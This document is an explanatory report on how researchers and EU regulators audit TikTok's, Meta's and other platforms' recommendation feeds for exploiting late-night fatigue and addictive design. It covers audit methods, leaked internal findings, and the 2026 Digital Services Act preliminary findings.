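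Even a clear result would show only a change in what the platform recommends. An artificial account doesn't get tired, and its rule makes it watch a cliffhanger to the end at 1 a.m. just as it does at 1 p.m. Researchers need real users to find out whether the extra cliffhangers keep anyone awake, or whether tired people find them harder to stop watching than rested people do.

### Data donation

With data donation, users download the records a platform holds on them and pass these to researchers, who can then study real behaviour over months or years. The Netflix autoplay trial described earlier used this method. So did Zannettou and colleagues in a 2024 study of TikTok, for which 347 users donated records covering about 9 million recommended videos. The longer participants had been using TikTok, the more time they spent on it each day.

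Donated usage records don't show what the same people would have done with another feed. Their use might have grown because the recommendations made it harder to stop, because the recommendations improved, or because their friends joined the platform. People who donate their data may also differ from those who refuse.

For the night-time question, donated records could show whether people's sessions run longer when their feeds contain more cliffhangers. They couldn't show whether the cliffhangers cause the longer sessions, since someone who is already wide awake and enjoying cliffhangers will be shown more of them. *TikTok and the Art of Personalization* combined donated records with an audit by comparing real users' feeds with those of automated accounts. A similar comparison could test whether the change in supply that an audit finds also appears in people's feeds.

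The company also decides what the downloaded file contains. In 2025 Amnesty International checked TikTok's export against the videos that Amnesty's automated accounts had watched and found that 10 to 15 per cent were missing, for reasons it couldn't establish. Watch times can be uncertain as well. Amnesty inferred them from the gap between one recommendation and the next, and treated any gap of more than five minutes as the end of a session. In a real person's records, a four-minute gap could mean that they watched a clip several times or that they fell asleep.

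### Reordering real users' feeds

A browser extension lets researchers run an experiment on a platform without the platform's cooperation. Volunteers install the extension, which reorders the posts the platform has sent before they appear on the screen. The researchers randomly assign volunteers to different orders and then compare the groups' behavior or survey answers. The extension that Milli and colleagues used to compare Twitter's ranking with stated preferences did not change what people saw.

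Piccardi and colleagues used the method on X during the 2024 US presidential campaign, with 1,256 participants over ten days. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic actions. The extension moved these posts down for some participants and up for others. People who saw fewer felt about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more felt about two points colder. This is direct evidence that the order of a real feed can change how people feel. It doesn't show that X set out to produce hostility, because the researchers chose both orders.

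Researchers could use the same design to test whether a platform exploits users' fatigue. After midnight, the extension would move cliffhangers down the feed for half the volunteers and leave the feed unchanged for the rest. The researchers would record when each person stopped and ask the next day whether they were glad to have stayed on. If volunteers with the changed feed stopped earlier and had fewer regrets, the platform's usual order would be keeping users from sleep they wanted. To show that tiredness was the reason, the researchers would also have to make the same change in the afternoon and find a smaller effect.

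Such an experiment would need many volunteers. By the rule of thumb in the previous section, a panel the size of Piccardi's, split into two equal groups, could reliably detect a change in use only if it were about 16 per cent or more. An extension can only rearrange what the platform has sent, so it can't add a video that the system never selected. It also works in a web browser, while people who scroll in bed mostly use an app.

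### Inferring the recommender from behaviour

Some researchers have tried to learn about a recommender from what people did, without seeing any recommendations. *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?* (Rystrøm, 2023) applied this approach to Amazon's book recommendations. It tested the theory that companies gain by making their customers more predictable. If that were happening, it should have become harder over time for customers to change their tastes.

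His measure, which Rakova and Chowdhury had proposed earlier, is called "barrier to exit". For each period it gives a customer a score in each category of books:

score = sum over the books rated (rating × how well the book fits the category)

It then sets thresholds two standard deviations above and below the customer's recent average. It counts a customer's preference as changed when their score goes above the upper threshold and later falls below the lower one. The barrier is the sum of the scores in between. Suppose the thresholds for cookbooks stay at 14 and 6, and a customer's scores are 15, 12, 9, 7 and 5. The barrier is 12 + 9 + 7 = 28. If the scores were 15, 9 and 5, the barrier would be 9, because the customer would have moved away from cookbooks with less activity in between.

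Rystrøm started with about 51 million ratings from 1998 to 2018 and fitted a statistical model that allowed for differences between customers, between categories and in how many books people rated. The barrier rose by an estimated 1.8 per cent a year, or about 43 per cent over 20 years, and this rise is very unlikely to be due to chance.

But the data contain only ratings and don't show what Amazon recommended. Amazon's system probably learns mostly from browsing and buying, which outsiders can't see. The barrier could also have risen without any influence from the recommender, for instance if customers began to rate books more generously, because the barrier is a sum of scores that rise with ratings. The measure can be calculated only for people who rate many books and then change their tastes, which left just over 50,000 of about 15 million customers, with few observations from the early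 years. Rystrøm concludes that he did not find a "smoking gun" for preference manipulation. His result is consistent with the theory, but also with Amazon's recommendations never having changed anyone's taste.

Guidotti, Patania and colleagues (2025), in *Why am I seeing this?*, try to identify which kind of recommender a platform uses. They train a model of user behaviour several times, each time assuming that a different kind of recommender chose what people saw, and then check which assumption makes the observed behaviour most probable. Small differences in probability compound over many choices. If one assumption gives each observed choice a probability of 0.6 and another gives it 0.5, then a record of 100 independent choices is about 80 million times more probable under the first.

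The researchers tested the method on simulated data built from academic networks, where the recommendations were papers and the behaviour was co-authorship. In most cases, the correct recommender ranked first. The main exception was a comparison model that used information about the future, which no real recommender has. They did not test the method on a social media platform, where the true system may not be among the candidates. In that case, the method would pick the closest match. Even a correct match would identify only a type of algorithm, such as one that recommends popular items. It wouldn't show what the company had trained the system to maximise, or whether users were worse off.

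Rystrøm suggests that future outside audits use artificial accounts, which can test the system without depending on who posts ratings. He also considers audits by the companies, which have the browsing and purchase records that he lacked. He argues that someone else must be able to verify a company's findings, because the company might not report those that embarrass it.

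## Audits that use the platform's own data and experiments

Artificial accounts can show what a feed recommends but not how people respond to it when they are tired, and volunteer panels are too small to reveal modest effects. A platform's staff can avoid both problems by changing the ranking for a million randomly chosen users, following them for a year and asking some of them how they feel. They can also run the ranking model on any viewing history without showing anyone the result. An auditor with the same access could look for exploitation that the company never checked for.

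### Past A/B tests

Each A/B test records how a change affected use, and often how a sample of users answered a survey. An auditor could search the archive of these tests for changes that raised use but lowered satisfaction, then check which ones the company launched. The following example uses an invented archive of 400 tests.

| Effect on use | Effect on satisfaction | Tests | Launched |
|---|---|---|---|
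| Up | Up | 120 | 90 (75%) |
| Up | Down | 80 | 48 (60%) |
| Down | Up | 70 | 7 (10%) |
| Down | Down | 130 | 0 |

This company launched 60 per cent of the changes that raised use but lowered satisfaction, and only 10 per cent of those that did the reverse. These decisions show that it gave use priority over satisfaction, even if none of its documents say so.

Satisfaction is much harder to measure than use, because few people answer surveys. If 10,000 people in each group answer, the difference between the groups has a standard error of √(2/10,000), or 0.014 standard deviations, so a fall of 0.005 would be too small to detect. But an auditor can average 100 such tests from the archive, each on different people. The average has a standard error of only 0.0014, so an average fall of 0.005 would be clear. A significant fall in a single test may still be due to chance, since about 25 of every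 1,000 changes with no effect on satisfaction would show one.

Platforms rarely measure sleep, but their logs contain a rough substitute, the longest gap in a person's activity between evening and morning. If a new ranking shortens that gap by five minutes on average, some people are probably staying up later or opening the app earlier in the morning. The gap can be longer than the person's sleep, since someone who closes one app at midnight may open another. Auditors would also need data from after each test ended, because effects can outlast the change, as they did in the sleep-reminder experiment.

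A company could hide a pattern by handing over only some of its tests, so the auditor would need the complete register of tests, including abandoned ones. Even that register would cover only the changes the company thought to try, and those tests usually ran for a week or two.

### A long-term comparison group

A company could measure its feed's effects over a year by keeping a random 1 per cent of users on a ranking that ignores watch time and relies more on what people say they want. It would keep the interface the same and compare this group with other users on night-time use, how often people exceed limits they set themselves, and whether they regret the previous day's sessions.

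The company could also use such a group to test for preference shift. After a year, it would show both groups the same posts and ask which they wanted more of. A difference would mean the two feeds had shaped people's tastes differently, though it wouldn't show which group's tastes were better for them.

The comparison can mislead if more people leave the platform under one feed than the other. Suppose each group starts with 100,000 people, and 80,000 stay on the normal feed but only 75,000 on the alternative. Of those who stay, 30 per cent regret their sessions on the normal feed and 24 per cent on the alternative. The alternative might look better only because dissatisfied people left it. If everyone who would leave the normal feed would also leave the alternative, the auditor can check the worst case by assuming that all 5,000 extra leavers would have reported regret. Adding them to the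 18,000 who did gives 23,000 out of 80,000, or about 29 per cent, still slightly below 30.

In the first section's example, where 100 million users each bring in 20 cents a day, a test group of one million who scroll a fifth less would cost the platform about $15 million a year. The comparison is also imperfect, because people in the group still have friends on the normal feed, and the model that ranks the posts they see was trained on data from all users.

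Random assignment would also help to evaluate safety features. In August 2026 Meta agreed, subject to court approval, to default time limits and late-night restrictions for American teenagers. In *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, Boutopoulou (2026) asks who will be able to check independently whether such measures work. If Meta introduced them to randomly chosen groups in stages over several months, an auditor could compare teenagers who already had the restrictions with those still waiting, and all of them would eventually get the restrictions.

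### Looking for vulnerability inside the model

An auditor with access to the ranking model can ask whether it has learned to recognise vulnerable people. Strümke and colleagues propose four checks:

1. Do the training data contain enough information to reveal the vulnerability? A model can't extract more than its data contain. Depression, for example, can show up as irregular hours of activity.
2. Does the model treat vulnerable people differently? If the auditor knows who is vulnerable, they can compare the model's scores for the two groups. Otherwise they can train a second model to recognise the vulnerability and see whether the two models single out the same people.
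3. Does the model represent the vulnerability internally? The auditor runs the data of vulnerable and other people through the network, records the activity of its internal layers, and tests whether that activity separates the two groups.
4. Does the model give a lot of weight to inputs associated with the vulnerability?

Applied to tiredness, the third check might show that a simple classifier, given only the network's internal activity, can tell tired sessions from rested ones 80 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Strümke and colleagues would take such a representation late in the network as a sign that the model uses the information. That is a reasonable suspicion but not proof, and even if the model does use the information, it might do so only to recommend quieter music.

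A more direct check is to run the model twice on the same person's history, changing only the signs of tiredness, such as the hour and scrolling speed. If the top 100 recommendations contain 20 cliffhangers in the rested version and 32 in the tired one, the model treats tired people differently. Finding out whether that harms them would still require an experiment on people who really are tired. Even if the third check finds nothing, the model could still exploit tired people through the hour alone.

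Strümke and colleagues didn't try their proposal on a real platform, which they say would be hard. The checks need data from people whose vulnerability is known, and the researchers consider collecting such data about mental illness too risky. They suggest generating artificial data from psychological descriptions, but that would test only for patterns psychologists have already described. Tiredness is easier to study because volunteers could wear sleep trackers and agree to share the results. The auditor also needs the model itself, which the researchers note only regulators and supervisory authorities can demand.

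### How far users can steer their recommendations

A model can trap people even without detecting their weaknesses, if its recommendations don't respond when people try to change what they are shown. *A Unified Causal Framework for Auditing Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns* (Sharma, Gupta et al., 2024) defines two measures of how much control people have over what they see.

Reachability is a user's power over their own recommendations. For a given item, it is

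the highest probability of that item being recommended after k steps that the user can achieve by changing their own feedback

Stability is protection from other people's behaviour. Sharma and colleagues calculate its opposite, instability:

the largest change in a user's recommendation probabilities that another user can cause by changing their feedback

Each measure has a past version and a future version. Suppose someone sees almost nothing but cat videos. The past version measures how their feed would look now if they had rated those videos differently. If it would have been more varied, the narrow feed reflects their own choices. The future version measures how the feed would change if they now took an interest in dogs. If it would still show them cat videos whatever they did, the system is denying them control.

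A small example shows how the numbers work. A system scores cat videos 3 and dog videos 1 for this user, and picks between them at random with

probability of an item = e^(β × its score) / sum of e^(β × score) over all items

A higher β makes the choice less random. The user can move the scores to 2 for cats and 2.5 for dogs by giving the best possible feedback for five steps. "Lift" is the new probability divided by the old one.

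| β | Chance of a dog video before | Chance after | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 62% | 5 |
| 5 | 0.005% | 92% | about 20,000 |

If a user had a 12 per cent chance of being shown a dog video, and another user could raise that to 50 per cent by changing their own ratings, the system would be unstable. It would be fairly stable if the other user could raise the chance only to 13 per cent.

Sharma and colleagues tested the measures on a public dataset of about a million film ratings from 6,040 people. An older method that matches users and films by fixed profiles gave people more reachability, but less stability, than a neural network that follows the order of their ratings. Less random recommendations produced far larger lifts, some around 1,000, and more stability. In their conclusion, however, they state the opposite about reachability, that it increases with more randomness. Either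 way, the results suggest caution about lift, since a huge lift may mainly mean that the item had almost no chance of being recommended to begin with.

An auditor can estimate both measures without access to the model's internals if they can send it altered histories and observe the results. In the film tests, the gains in reachability found this way were smaller than those found with full access.

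High reachability doesn't make a feed safe, because it measures what someone could achieve with perfect feedback, while a tired person mostly gives feedback by continuing to watch. A feed that responds strongly to every long view has high reachability but may fill up with cliffhangers after one night of such viewing. Kaplan and colleagues' tests of TikTok's "Not Interested" button come closer to measuring the control ordinary users have.

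### Yearly audits under the DSA

Article 37 of the DSA requires very large platforms to have an independent auditor check their compliance at least once a year. The platform chooses and pays the auditor, and must give it access to all relevant data and premises. To protect the auditor's independence, the law bans fees that depend on the result, limits an auditor to ten consecutive years with one platform, and bars it from selling the platform related services for a year before and after the audit. If the audit opinion isn't positive, the platform has a month to state how it will carry out the auditor's recommendations or justify not following them.

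The risk assessments and audits published under the EU's Digital Services Act offer little help in judging whether feeds exploit people. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) points out that these reports compare companies' conduct with the risks named in the law and don't address whether companies are keeping users safe. The article examines how twelve services' 2026 filings treat age checks, generative AI, scams, and the EU's guidelines on protecting minors. Those guidelines cover recommender systems, and Meta's risk assessment describes the guidelines as "fully integrated", but outsiders can't tell from that phrase how teenagers are affected, such as whether they go to bed earlier.

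This is partly because auditors assess whether platforms meet their duties, and many duties concern what a platform provides. An auditor can confirm that a platform offers a feed that isn't based on profiling and still learn nothing about how its normal feed affects users. To learn that, the auditor would have to run tests like those above or examine the platform's own tests.

Critics also doubt that an auditor will be strict with a client that can replace it. Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt warned in *Taming the Few* (2021) that auditors who depend on a few very large platforms could end up serving those platforms' interests. The best evidence that such incentives matter comes from pollution control. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Duflo and colleagues, reports an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories hired and paid their own auditors. For a random set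 of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories polluted less. The experiment can't separate the effect of central payment from that of the rechecks, but the EU could adopt both.

Auditors sometimes give bad ratings to the companies that pay them. Scott and Jahangir report that FTI Consulting has rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors two years in a row. But it is easy to see whether a site checks ages. An auditor has more freedom to be lenient about the effects of a ranking, because there is no agreed standard for judging them.

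### Data for vetted researchers

Under Article 40, outside researchers can apply to a platform for public data, such as posts. For anything else, they apply to a national regulator, which vets them and then requests the data on their behalf. The regulator in the platform's home country decides. The Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán (2025), had that role for 15 of the 25 platforms and search engines covered at the time.

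In principle, the second route gives researchers much of the data that the tests above need. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2025) lists examples of what they can request, including individual histories of what people saw and did, the data used to personalise recommendations, and the results of A/B tests on new features. Berlin's Weizenbaum Institute adds internal documentation to the list. A company can't automatically refuse a request on commercial grounds, but it can ask to supply the data more securely. Effects on people's physical and mental wellbeing count as a systemic risk, so a study of how feeds affect sleep should qualify.

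Even when this route works, it provides only data that already exist, so researchers can't use it to make a company set up a long-term comparison group. Access to the ranking model itself is more a matter for regulators, who can require a platform to explain how it designs and tests its recommender. Researchers may also have to work on the platform's own computers. TikTok's *Vetted researcher data access* offers data on "public health, minors, and well-being" and suggests TikTok's own computing environment as one way to analyse them, although the Irish regulator decides.

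Researchers have been able to apply for platform data since 28 October 2025. Goanta and Iamnitchi applied that day for TikTok data on paid political content, as they describe in *If at first you don't succeed* (2026). The Irish regulator rejected their application on five of seven points in February 2026. They had not proved that they worked at universities, because their documents were not in one of the regulator's official languages. They had also expected Dutch law to govern an application made in the Netherlands, but Irish law did. They advise treating an application as a legal procedure and involving the university's lawyers and security staff from the start.

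By 19 May 2026, regulators had received 49 applications from researchers for data access, mostly about illegal content, advertising transparency and AI features, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). A Commission official said in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026) that no researcher had yet obtained data.

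Funding is another obstacle. Klinger, Ohme and Seiling (2026) explain in *Open Sesame?* that researchers must have funding before they apply for data, but funders usually want to know that the data will be available. Researchers must also describe the data they need without seeing what the company holds. Platforms have to publish data catalogues to help with this, but few contain meaningful information, according to Klinger and colleagues, who give Meta's as an example of a poor one.

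Requests for public data have succeeded more often. TikTok accepted 34 per cent of them in the second half of 2024 and 76 per cent in the first half of 2025, and YouTube's rate rose from 33 to 61 per cent. Enforcement may push these rates up further. X was fined €120 million in December 2025, including €40 million for obstructing access to public data, according to Tech Policy Press' *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*. But researchers can't tell from public posts alone whether a feed exploits anyone, because the posts don't show who saw what, or when.

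### What internal documents have revealed

So far, the public has learned more about companies' own findings from leaks and lawsuits than from audits. In October 2024 more than a dozen American attorneys general sued TikTok. Kentucky's complaint quoted internal material in blacked-out passages that were still readable, and the broadcaster NPR reported them on 11 October.

According to the complaint, a TikTok document stated that "compulsive usage also interferes with essential personal responsibilities like sufficient sleep". An executive said children watched TikTok because its algorithm was very good, and worried about what their viewing displaced: "I literally mean sleep, and eating". The complaint also describes a test of a tool that prompted teenagers after an hour of use, in which average use fell from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107. A project manager wrote, "Our goal is not to reduce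 the time spent." TikTok replied that the complaint "cherry-picks misleading quotes and takes outdated documents out of context", and pointed to safety features such as default time limits for minors.

The test result is the most informative of these extracts because it shows that TikTok had measured how little the tool did. The sentence about sleep is weaker evidence than it looks, because it is unclear whether TikTok had studied its own users or was summarising published research, and the sentence doesn't separate the effects of the ranking from those of the rest of the app.

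Kentucky's most quoted figure shows how an extract can mislead. The state alleges in its complaint that TikTok found it takes 260 videos to form a habit. Since a video can be as short as eight seconds, the state concludes that a user can become addicted in under 35 minutes. But a habit isn't an addiction, and many videos last longer than eight seconds. The people who reach 260 videos also liked the app most to begin with, so the figure may be weak evidence of how the videos affected them.

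In November 2021 *The Wall Street Journal* reported on Facebook research in the files that Frances Haugen, a former employee, had taken from the company. In that research, about one user in eight reported compulsive use that affected their sleep, work, parenting or relationships. Facebook answered that problematic use isn't the same as addiction and that it had built tools to help people manage their time.

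Two years earlier, the company's researchers had published a much lower figure. In *Understanding Perceptions of Problematic Facebook Use* (2019), Cheng, Burke and Davis combined a survey of 20,000 American users with records of their activity on the site. They estimated that at most 3.1 per cent had problematic use. These people rated Facebook as more valuable than other users did. They also spent more time on it, particularly at night, but a smaller share of that time in the News Feed, so the feed may not have caused their late-night use.

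A brief by plaintiffs suing Meta, made public in November 2025, alleges that the same survey found mild problems in another 55 per cent of users, which the published paper left out. The share of users reported as affected can therefore be 3 per cent, under the company's narrow definition, or 58 per cent, under the broad definition of the plaintiffs, who describe even the mild cases as addiction.

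The same brief describes Project Mercury, a 2020 study in which people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. The plaintiffs say Meta dropped the project because it disliked the result. Meta says that it stopped the study because the method was flawed, and that the plaintiffs rely on "cherry-picked quotes and misinformed opinions". Meta's objection has some merit, since participants' expectations can affect their answers. But the result points in the same direction as the much larger deactivation study described earlier, and concerns about the method were a reason to run a better study.

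The brief also quotes a Meta researcher who called Instagram "a drug" in a chat with colleagues. A court can treat the remark as some evidence of what employees believed, but not of how many users lose sleep. Estimating that number would require the full surveys and experiments, including the questions, information about who didn't answer, and the results that neither side chose to quote.

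## How existing European law is applied to harmful feeds

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest platforms to look for harm their services may cause and to reduce it. A regulator can act against a company that didn't look properly or didn't do enough, without having to prove that its feed manipulated a particular person. In 2026 the European Commission reached preliminary findings of this kind against TikTok twice and against Meta once. Another EU law, the AI Act, bans some manipulative systems, but the ban's conditions are so strict that it probably doesn't cover most feeds.

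### What the DSA requires

Article 34 requires every platform with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess its "systemic risks" once a year, meaning risks that arise from its design, how it functions or how people use it. Lievens, Shala and Verdoodt list four groups of these risks in *Just One More Video…* (2026), an article on the constitutional law blog Verfassungsblog: the spread of illegal content, harm to fundamental rights, harm to elections and public security, and a last group that includes harm to public health, minors and people's physical and mental wellbeing. For each risk, the company has to consider how its recommender system contributes.

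In the last group, any "actual or foreseeable" negative effect on minors or public health counts, but consequences for the wellbeing of people in general must be "serious". A feed that makes a 15-year-old lose some sleep is therefore easier to bring under the law than one that does the same to an adult.

Article 35 requires the company to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures to reduce the risks it finds. These can include changing the interface or the recommender.

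Two duties mentioned earlier deal directly with recommenders. Article 27 requires platforms to publish their main ranking criteria and explain why these matter most, and Article 38 requires very large platforms to offer a feed not based on profiling.

Neither article would do much to stop feeds from exploiting fatigue. A company can truthfully state that it ranks by predicted watch time while its model learns which clips keep tired people watching. Someone who can't put the phone down at 1 a.m. is also unlikely to switch feeds in the settings. Even if they do, a feed without profiling could still rank clips by how long the average viewer watches them at that hour.

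### What a regulator has to show

Suppose a company changes its feed's ranking and finds that 14-year-olds then use the app 8 per cent more after midnight. To prove that the feed manipulated a particular child, an investigator would have to find out what that child would have done under the old ranking and whether the child wanted the extra viewing. To prove a breach of Article 34 of the Digital Services Act, the investigator may only need to show that the company had the figure and left it out of its risk assessment.

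An early case concerned TikTok Lite, an app that TikTok launched in France and Spain in April 2024. Users earned points for watching videos, liking them and inviting friends, and could exchange the points for vouchers. The Commission objected that TikTok had not assessed the risks before the launch, and it did not have to show that anyone had become addicted. In August 2024 TikTok made a binding commitment to withdraw the rewards from the EU.

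*Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) examines a full risk assessment, TikTok's 2025 report. In it, TikTok acknowledged that repeated viewing of some videos may harm wellbeing even if each video complies with its rules. But TikTok rated this risk only as part of a broad category, "online engagement risks", which also includes social comparison and long hours of use. It rated the category's severity as medium-high, its probability as likely, and the risk remaining after its safeguards as medium. The report contains little about how often the feed follows one sad video with another.

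TikTok's main safeguard is "dispersion", which is meant to break up runs of similar videos that don't violate any rule. But to support its "medium" rating, TikTok counted the videos it had removed for breaking its rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges. As Isola points out, removals can't show whether dispersion works, because the two measures apply to different videos. TikTok also evaluated its user tools by how many people adopt them, which doesn't show whether the tools change anyone's feed.

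A regulator can establish all this by reading the report. But finding that a company assessed a risk badly doesn't prove that its feed harmed anyone, or show how many people it hurt. The company might also respond by improving the report without changing the feed. Article 35 is meant to prevent that by requiring measures to be both well documented and effective.

### TikTok's addictive design

The first finding came on 6 February 2026, two years after the Commission opened its proceedings against TikTok. It covered infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the personalised recommender. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), the evidence consisted of TikTok's risk assessments, internal data and documents, its answers to questions, published research, and interviews with experts in fields such as behavioural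 addiction.

The Commission says that TikTok disregarded important signs of compulsive use, including how much time minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it. Lievens and colleagues report that a spokesperson described TikTok as by far the most-used platform after midnight among 13- to 18-year-olds. That is a good reason for a company to investigate, which is what matters under Article 34. It doesn't show that the ranking keeps teenagers awake, because those who are awake anyway may simply open the most popular app.

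The Commission also claims that by constantly "rewarding" people with new content, TikTok's design fuels the urge to scroll and puts the brain into "autopilot mode". The public evidence for this is weaker than the wording suggests. As described earlier, a small experiment linked infinite scroll to poorer memory for posts, and the claim that unpredictable rewards keep people scrolling rests mainly on an analogy with slot machines. The Commission may have better evidence in TikTok's internal data, but it still hadn't published the findings themselves a month after announcing them.

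The Commission's criticism of TikTok's safeguards has firmer support. It found that the screen-time tools are easy to dismiss and that parental controls take time and skill to set up. This fits the internal test described in Kentucky's complaint, in which a prompt after an hour of use reduced teenagers' average use by only 1.5 minutes a day.

The Commission wants TikTok to change the basic design of its app, for example by disabling infinite scroll "over time", introducing effective screen-time breaks, including at night, and adapting the recommender. TikTok called the Commission's findings a "categorically false and entirely meritless depiction of our platform" and promised to challenge them by every available means, according to Stokel-Walker (2026), *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*.

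### Instagram and Facebook

On 10 July 2026 the Commission made similar preliminary findings about Meta, using the same kinds of evidence. *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026) states that Meta disregarded information it had about how long minors use the two platforms at night, and failed to consider how tuning formats such as reels and stories could lead to excessive use.

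Meta relied on safeguards such as time-management tools that are on by default for teenagers. The Commission concluded that these tools are easy to dismiss and don't meaningfully reduce use. It was also unimpressed by Meta's tips and links to mental health resources, which are on a separate "safety centre" page.

The Commission wants Meta to switch off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, introduce effective breaks and make its recommender "less engagement-oriented". People could still turn these features back on, as about half of those who had turned autoplay off in the Netflix trial planned to do, so the new defaults would mainly affect people who never change their settings. Changing the recommender could matter more, but the Commission's announcement doesn't specify how much engagement may still count in the ranking or how anyone would measure it.

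Meta can examine the Commission's file and reply in writing. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU*, puts the largest possible fine at $12 billion. The Commission is still investigating separately whether Facebook's and Instagram's recommenders create rabbit holes.

### TikTok's rabbit holes

The finding of 6 November 2026 concerned TikTok's recommender itself. According to Martin (2026), *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, officials described it as the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major social media platform's engagement-based recommendations.

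The Commission obtained internal documents and data, and analysed about 20,000 videos with the help of psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. It deliberately chose videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules, such as those from the "what I eat in a day" trend. Officials argued that such videos can look harmless one at a time but do damage through repetition. One official said the investigators had not needed access to the exact algorithm.

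Officials are keeping the test methods secret so that platforms can't game them, which is sensible but makes the evidence hard for outsiders to judge. If the 20,000 videos came from test accounts, the amount of information they carry depends on how many accounts there were. With the intra-account correlation of 0.05 used earlier, 20,000 videos from 10 accounts would carry about as much information as 200 independent videos, while the same number from 200 accounts would carry about as much as 3,400.

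In the third finding, the Commission says TikTok identified some of the risks in its own assessments but failed to analyse them properly or introduce suitable safeguards. Unlike the first two findings, this one doesn't depend on night-time use. Martin reports the Commission's view of three existing tools: dispersion is ineffective, refreshing the feed helps only briefly, and the "not interested" button stops working after a while. According to the Commission's press release, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026), the button stops working partly because the algorithm prioritises viewing time over a user's choice to see less of something.

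Kaplan and colleagues' tests only partly support this. When their accounts kept marking cooking videos "Not Interested", those videos fell to about the level seen on an account without personalisation. But a real person may watch a sad video to the end and only then press the button. If viewing time counts for more than the button, that person's feed may hardly change.

TikTok may already have good data on dispersion. Martin cites a Bloomberg report on an internal review, which found that TikTok withheld changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects from a control group of about 10 per cent of its users. The group included Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old who killed himself in February 2022 after seeing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. We can't tell from his death what the changes would have done for him, but comparing the whole group with other users could show how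 much they reduced repetition. TikTok's published risk assessment doesn't show this.

Bot Mutiny lists four changes that the Commission wants:

- rely more on what users explicitly say they prefer
- stop using viewing time as an indicator for recommendations
- make user controls easier to find and use
- test the algorithm regularly

Dropping viewing time from the score would probably change the feed most. In the first section's example of three videos, this gives the friend's holiday clip a score of 0.80, the cooking lesson 0.40 and the pressure-washing compilation 0.14. The compilation came first when each second of viewing added 0.01. But the model would still learn from likes, comments and shares, which can also be impulsive. Someone with an eating disorder may also explicitly ask for more dieting videos.

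TikTok replied that the Commission had made "fundamentally inaccurate" statements that misrepresent its platform's architecture and its commitment to safety. It also argues that its controls let users decide what they see, but the Commission says those controls don't work well enough.

### No final decisions yet

All three findings are preliminary. As of 16 November 2026, TikTok had yet to respond formally to the latest one, according to Dittmer, and neither finding about its feed had led to a final decision or binding commitments. In its case against X, the Commission issued its final decision about 17 months after its preliminary findings, as Julian Morgan notes in *Press-Release Governance* (Verfassungsblog, 2026). At that pace, it would decide on TikTok's addictive design in July 2027, on Meta in December 2027 and on TikTok's rabbit holes in April 2028. Appeals could then take years.

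A company found to have broken the law can be fined up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover. ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, doesn't publish its revenue, but Stokel-Walker cites a report that it hoped to reach $186 billion in 2025. Six per cent of that would be about $11 billion.

The cases could also end earlier, because Article 71 lets a company offer commitments that the Commission can make binding. Morgan thinks the preliminary findings make most sense as the start of a negotiation over such commitments. They let the Commission ask for specific changes before any court has tested whether it may demand them, and Meta could agree to a redesign to avoid years of uncertainty. A negotiated change might reach users sooner than a court victory, but the public would learn less about the evidence, and no judge would clarify what the law requires.

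### Whether the law is clear enough

Morgan also doubts that a court would uphold the findings, although he accepts that the harm is real. Under EU law, an authority may punish a company only for breaking a rule that was clear enough at the time for the company to know what it had to do. Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA don't mention infinite scroll or autoplay, and the DSA doesn't define addictive design. Morgan thinks a company could not have worked out from "assess and mitigate systemic risks" that it had to "switch off autoplay by default".

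Under Article 35(3) of the Digital Services Act, the Commission can clarify how to reduce particular risks by publishing guidelines after a public consultation, but it has issued none on addictive design for users in general. The courts have not settled what a systemic risk is either. In a 2025 judgment on Amazon, the EU's General Court treated it as a large-scale risk to society but declined to adopt measurable criteria like those used in financial regulation.

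Earlier work by Lievens and colleagues can help answer Morgan. They read recitals 81 and 83, part of the DSA's explanatory preamble, as confirming that addictive features are among the risks a company must assess. Recital 83 refers to interface design that may stimulate behavioural addictions. Article 35 itself lists changes to a platform's design and recommender as possible measures for reducing risks.

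The Commission also published guidelines in July 2025 on Article 28, which protects minors. They recommend turning off autoplay and notifications by default for minors, and not exposing them to endless scrolling. They also encourage platforms to adopt the same measures for everyone. Companies that read the guidelines had reason to expect the Commission to object to autoplay.

This answer works better for minors than for adults, because the guidelines only encourage such measures for adults. It also works better for recent conduct, because the Commission opened its cases against TikTok and Meta in 2024, before the guidelines existed.

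The objection is strong against the changes the Commission wants and weaker against its finding that the companies assessed their risks badly. Even if a company could not have foreseen that it would have to switch off autoplay, it could easily have foreseen that an assessment of risks to children's health should consider how late children stay on the app. If a court separated the two questions, the Commission could win on Article 34 and still have to justify each change it demands under Article 35.

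People who want stricter enforcement also complain that the standards are unclear. Dittmer of Amnesty International, which ran the rabbit-hole tests described earlier, argues that the DSA doesn't set clear requirements but still leaves regulators to prove a breach. She wants binding design standards that companies must prove they meet.

"Wellbeing" is another undefined term. In *Towards a Legal Concept of Digital Well-Being* (Verfassungsblog, 2026), Baranowska and Malgieri propose a two-part test. The first part is whether the platform captures attention excessively, judged by the time people spend, their loss of control over that time and what they are exposed to. The second is whether this harms their autonomy, health or participation in social life. A regulator could then act on a loss of autonomy without diagnosing anyone with an addiction.

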